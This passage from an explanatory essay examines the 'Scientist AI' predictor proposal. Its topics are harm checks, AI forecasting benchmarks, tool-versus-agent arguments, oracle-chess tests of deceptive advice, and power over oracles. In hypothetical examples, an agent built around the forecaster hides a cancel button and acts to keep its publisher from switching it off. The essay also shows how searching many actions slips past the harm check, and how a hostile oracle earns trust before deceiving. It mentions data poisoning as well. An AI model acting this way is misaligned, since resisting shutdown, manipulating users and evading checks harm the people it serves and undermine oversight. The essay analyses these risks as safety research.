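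When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning. He had arguments that it shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. He and his colleagues propose testing for it with pairs of questions that differ only in form, one about a claim and one about the fact, and checking whether answers stay the same after paraphrase or translation. These tests would catch a predictor that confuses the two forms, but they would be less likely to catch one that consistently gives the experts' opinion, because that opinion would also stay the same after translation.

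Another questioner worried that an attacker could plant false statements in the data. Rewriting the data gives some protection, because it turns a planted web page into a record that the page contained a claim. It protects much less if the attacker can fake a measurement or corrupt the software that does the rewriting.

### What the network leaves unsaid

A network may contain information that never appears in its answers. The problem of getting it to report that information is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Bengio doesn't claim to solve it. According to the summary of his talk, the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie", so people can trust it when it is confident.

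With a margin of 10%, the relevant errors are those where the predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or below 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such errors become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. Since each of these errors is a gap of more than five percentage points, the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. The guarantee also allows errors on rare questions, and a harmful plan might need only those.

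Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio proposes asking whether the posterior probability of harm lies within a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer, which the predictor could in principle work out. In the interview, he added that the system would estimate how reliable its own figures were, so that the code could reject questions where reliability was low.

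The Explainer gives people another way to find hidden information, because it has to put its reasons into words. If the reasons look plausible but don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises that. Bengio and colleagues concede that some of what a network represents may have no verbal form. They argue that this unspoken content could do serious harm only by producing many false answers about safety, and they rely on the bound to make that unlikely. The reply is consistent, but it means that safety depends on the bound wherever the explanations fail.

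### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers the risk that the predictor itself is dangerous, but not the risk that people use its honest answers to do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and let the public ask only factual questions that don't concern the behaviour of agents. This would stop someone from asking how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. Taken literally, it would also stop the saver from asking what other savers will do.

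The theorem does not cover honest mistakes either, because it measures danger by the posterior rather than by what would really happen. If all the evidence wrongly suggested that a medicine was safe, a predictor that called it safe would count as honest and harmless. Bengio and colleagues also set aside attacks through cleverly worded questions, interactions between several predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor.

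LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, lists misuse, honest mistakes and larger agents as exclusions, but also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is too strong for the system as a whole, because the bank forecast was accurate and the code still withheld it, since releasing it would have done harm. The paper claims more narrowly, and more convincingly, that training that brings a predictor closer to the posterior also makes it harder for the predictor to keep up a pattern of false answers.

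Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised the criticism that people could too easily turn such an oracle into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal. Bengio replied that he is extending the mathematics to cover agents because the world is demanding them. He also said the work would not take a decade, because it can reuse the methods behind today's most advanced models.

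## What a system that only predicts is good for

People ask for a prediction because they have something to decide, and even a perfect predictor leaves part of the decision to them.

The simplest use is to forecast a single event. Someone first has to turn a vague hope into a question with a definite answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a trial of a system from the company FutureSearch. Prompted by a new philanthropic project to end the common cold, the blogger asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes the system answered 7%. A donor would still have to put a value on success. If success were worth ten times the project's cost, the expected return would be 70 cents on the dollar, and if it were worth a hundred times the cost, 7 dollars. But the 7% also includes ways for colds to halve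 without the project, so the donor needs a second forecast for a world in which nobody funds it.

Scientists could use a predictor to rank hypotheses. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, their predictor would average over both and have no drive to find out more. People have to run the experiments, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, points out that forecasts can help them choose which ones. Suppose each theory has a 50% chance of being right. In one experiment, the first theory gives a 90% chance of a positive result and the second gives 10%. In another, the figures are 60% and 40%. Either result of the first experiment would raise the probability of one theory to 90%, while either result of the second would raise it only to 60%. People then weigh that difference against the cost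 and danger of each experiment.

A predictor can also check what another AI system proposes to do, for instance by estimating whether a piece of code would create a security risk. LawZero's harm check does this for answers, using a definition of harm and a limit that people choose. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it. Withholding a forecast usually leaves things as they were, but a driving system that blocks a swerve has to do something else. When the proposal is an action, people must therefore also supply a safe alternative, and Bengio and colleagues call for a cautious default.

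To compare plans, people have to draw them up and decide how much they value each result. A city might learn from a forecast that a sea wall would save two more lives a year than a drainage scheme and cost $40 million more, but the city would still have to decide whether the wall is worth the extra money.

### How well AI systems forecast

The most direct comparison with people comes from FutureEval, a series of contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of experienced human forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answers the same questions about coming events as a team of the best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the Pros for each contest, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

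| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but scores varied so much between questions that a modest difference between the teams could have gone undetected. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots come close to the Pros.

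ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, combines questions that software generates from databases, such as economic statistics, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, reports that in October 2025 the model GPT-4.5 had a mean squared error of 0.101 on the benchmark, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found no significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

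Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. The benchmark also shows entrants the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with the prices they had seen. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters, reliably did better. An entrant could therefore get close to the top on market questions by copying the price.

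The complaint about old human forecasts doesn't apply to FutureEval, because the Pros make new ones each season. Together, the two contests support the claim that the best AI systems roughly match very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but they don't show that AI systems are better. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

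Cost and speed are clearer advantages. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

The contests leave out much of what people want from an oracle. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and nobody has had time to test today's systems on forecasts over decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The institute now plans to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and replay it many times. They can then compare a causal forecast with the change's actual effect, which is impossible for a country's economy. Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor.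 In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and the post lists this among their failures.

Nor do these contests test whether a system would steer events, because a forecast on Metaculus hardly changes the price of oil.

### How the best systems work

The leading systems whose developers have described them take many steps between reading a question and stating a probability. Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, filters the results by relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final figure. Within two minutes of the blogger's question about colds, FutureSearch's system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites.

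This extra work improves the forecasts. In a Metaculus contest in autumn 2025, the five best elaborate systems beat simple versions of the same models by 5 to 11 points a question. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good surrounding software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Prize-winning systems called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven times for the others. In one test on live questions, removing search made the squared error 3.6 times as large.

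The underlying model still matters a lot. In the first four contests, simple bots with the newest models reached the top five. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which won the Metaculus Cup.

Developers can also rerun their systems on past events, provided that the model has no information about what happened. This is hard to ensure, because telling a model to ignore information it has doesn't work well.

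A program that chooses its own searches is a small agent, even if it only reads. It also isn't perfectly confined, because each search query goes to a computer that someone else controls.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for systems that only advise in a 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. He called such a system a tool, and thought researchers who worried about powerful AI had been too quick to assume it would be an agent.

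In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen replied that a system that acts for itself will beat one that waits for a person to approve each step, so competition will favour agents. He also argued that a system becomes more intelligent if it can choose which data to examine and which calculations to run. If so, someone who wanted only good answers would still have a reason to build an agent.

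Forecasting now provides good evidence for Branwen's second argument. The task is pure prediction, and systems that decide what to look up do better than systems that don't. But these systems need only the freedom to do research, so their success doesn't show that a forecaster would improve if it could also send emails or move money.

The evidence for his first argument is less direct. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. If a forecast takes ten minutes and a person then reviews it for an hour, the review is most of the delay, so a firm that trades on forecasts has a reason to skip it. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That return was the sixth-best in the market's history,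 so it is far from typical, and it doesn't show whether a person approved the trades. Outside forecasting, people already let agents act faster than anyone can check. Fornasiere and colleagues cite self-driving cars and coding agents, whose mistakes already do harm.

LawZero proposes letting people build agents but keeping the goals out of the predictor. Ordinary code would hold the goal and propose actions, and the predictor would estimate the harm of each one. This design keeps some of the advantage that Branwen described, because the part that generates ideas can explore freely while the predictor evaluates what it finds. But the harm check takes time. It needs one forecast with the action and one without it, so an agent that takes 1,000 steps needs at least 2,000 extra forecasts. A company that dropped the human reviewer to save time might drop this check too.

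### An agent made of forecasts

Anyone with access to a predictor can build an agent from it in four steps:

1. A program lists some possible actions.
2. It asks the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a goal.
3. It takes the action with the highest probability.
4. It records the result and starts again.

The predictor in this loop can be honest and have no goals, yet the program as a whole pursues one. Suppose a magazine gives the program the goal of reaching 10,000 subscribers by December. The predictor correctly answers that a better website would give a 30% chance of success and that hiding the "cancel" button would give a 50% chance, so the program hides the button.

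Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the publisher will notice and switch the program off, which would make the plan fail. The chance of success falls to 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If another action on the list would hide the button and also stop the publisher from switching the program off, it would raise the chance back to 50%, and the program would choose it. Nobody gave the program the aim of staying switched on, but the aim arises because the program picks the highest number in a list of true forecasts. A manager who always does whatever has the best forecast follows the same procedure herself, although she may refuse an outrageous suggestion.

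Some of the earlier safeguards still help. If developers trained the predictor to have no stake in outcomes, putting it in a loop doesn't give it one. The system's goal is then in code that an auditor can read, which is safer than a goal hidden in a network. Developers lose this advantage if they choose between versions of the predictor by how many subscribers each brings in.

Other safeguards lose much of their value when a program queries an oracle in a loop and acts on every answer. An episodic reward, which scores each answer separately, gives the oracle no reason to plan across questions, but the program does that planning. A short list of permitted actions limits each step, but the program can combine many steps. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody acted on its answer, so it is of little use to this program.

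The harm check is also more likely to fail when a program searches for actions than when a person proposes one. Suppose the predictor misses the danger in one harmful action out of 1,000. If someone proposes a single harmful action by mistake, the check will almost certainly stop it. But if harmful short cuts serve the goal best, a program might evaluate 10,000 of them. About ten would pass the check, and the program would take the most effective of those ten.

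Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand this kind of optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need such a definition for a predictor that doesn't search for loopholes, and their theorem excludes agents that people build on top of the predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents. That objection holds for a loop like the magazine's, but not for a predictor that only answers a person's questions.

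### Advice that the reader cannot check

A person can refuse a bad suggestion only if she recognises it as bad. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) propose a way to study this problem. A chess player gets advice from an oracle that plays far better than she does. A random draw determines whether the oracle's advice is meant to make her win or lose. She knows the odds but not the result of the draw, and the odds are bad enough that she would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it.

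The researchers would first train a program to act as the player, along with the two kinds of oracle and an opponent, over millions of games. People could take the player's role later. The player would pick a move before hearing the advice, so the researchers could see when the advice changed the player's choice. They would then measure how likely the oracle must be to be friendly before the player benefits from listening to it. If players should ignore any oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, that would be worse for oracle designs than a 20% threshold.

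A hostile oracle can't suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to find moves that look good and fail several turns later. Even a friendly oracle might have to recommend a weaker move that the player can recognise as good, because the strongest move may look absurd to her. She would then lose part of the benefit of the oracle's skill.

Miller and colleagues also describe a simpler game. A player opens two of many doors, and the oracle suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A hostile oracle would never point to the great prize, so a player who finds it by following the first suggestion can trust the second.

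If one door also hides a trap that works only on the second try, finding the great prize no longer proves that the oracle is friendly. Suppose the great prize is worth 10, the small prize 4 and the trap −100. A hostile oracle will now let the player have the great prize to win her trust. Both kinds of oracle make the same first suggestion, so she can't learn from it which kind she has. Following the second suggestion is worthwhile only if she was already more than 96% sure that the oracle was friendly, because otherwise the risk of losing 100 outweighs the chance of gaining 4.

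The paper proposes these tests but reports no games. Its authors warn that developers who outwit a chess oracle might become overconfident about a more general one. The game with the trap still shows why a long record of accurate forecasts on small questions is weak evidence about a question where the system would gain far more by deceiving. To trust its answer to such a question, readers need some reason to believe that the system has no hostile aim, and that reason can come only from how its developers built and trained it.

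### Who holds the oracle

Even a completely trustworthy oracle gives its owner an advantage over everyone else. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 40 cents, and the oracle correctly puts the probability at 60%. The owner expects to make 20 cents on each contract. If every trader had the same forecast, the price would rise to 60 cents and the expected profit would disappear. Owners therefore have a reason to keep their best forecasts secret. If the public trusts the oracle, its owner could also buy contracts on a crowdfunding campaign's success and then publish a forecast that brings in more pledges.

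A market for AI forecasts is already forming. Veniamin Veselovsky, co-founder of Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy them. He expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for ordinary investors, and worries that Russia or China may have better systems. A government could use accurate forecasts to plan for an epidemic, but an honest oracle would also answer if the government asked which opposition leader's arrest would provoke the smallest protest.

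The harm check could block that question, but whoever runs the oracle decides what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues give the concentration of economic or political resources in a single actor as an example of a harm the check could cover. An owner who wants such power has no reason to include it and can switch the check off. Restricting access, as Fornasiere and colleagues propose, also makes the oracle more valuable to those who keep access, so outsiders would need some way to see what those people ask.
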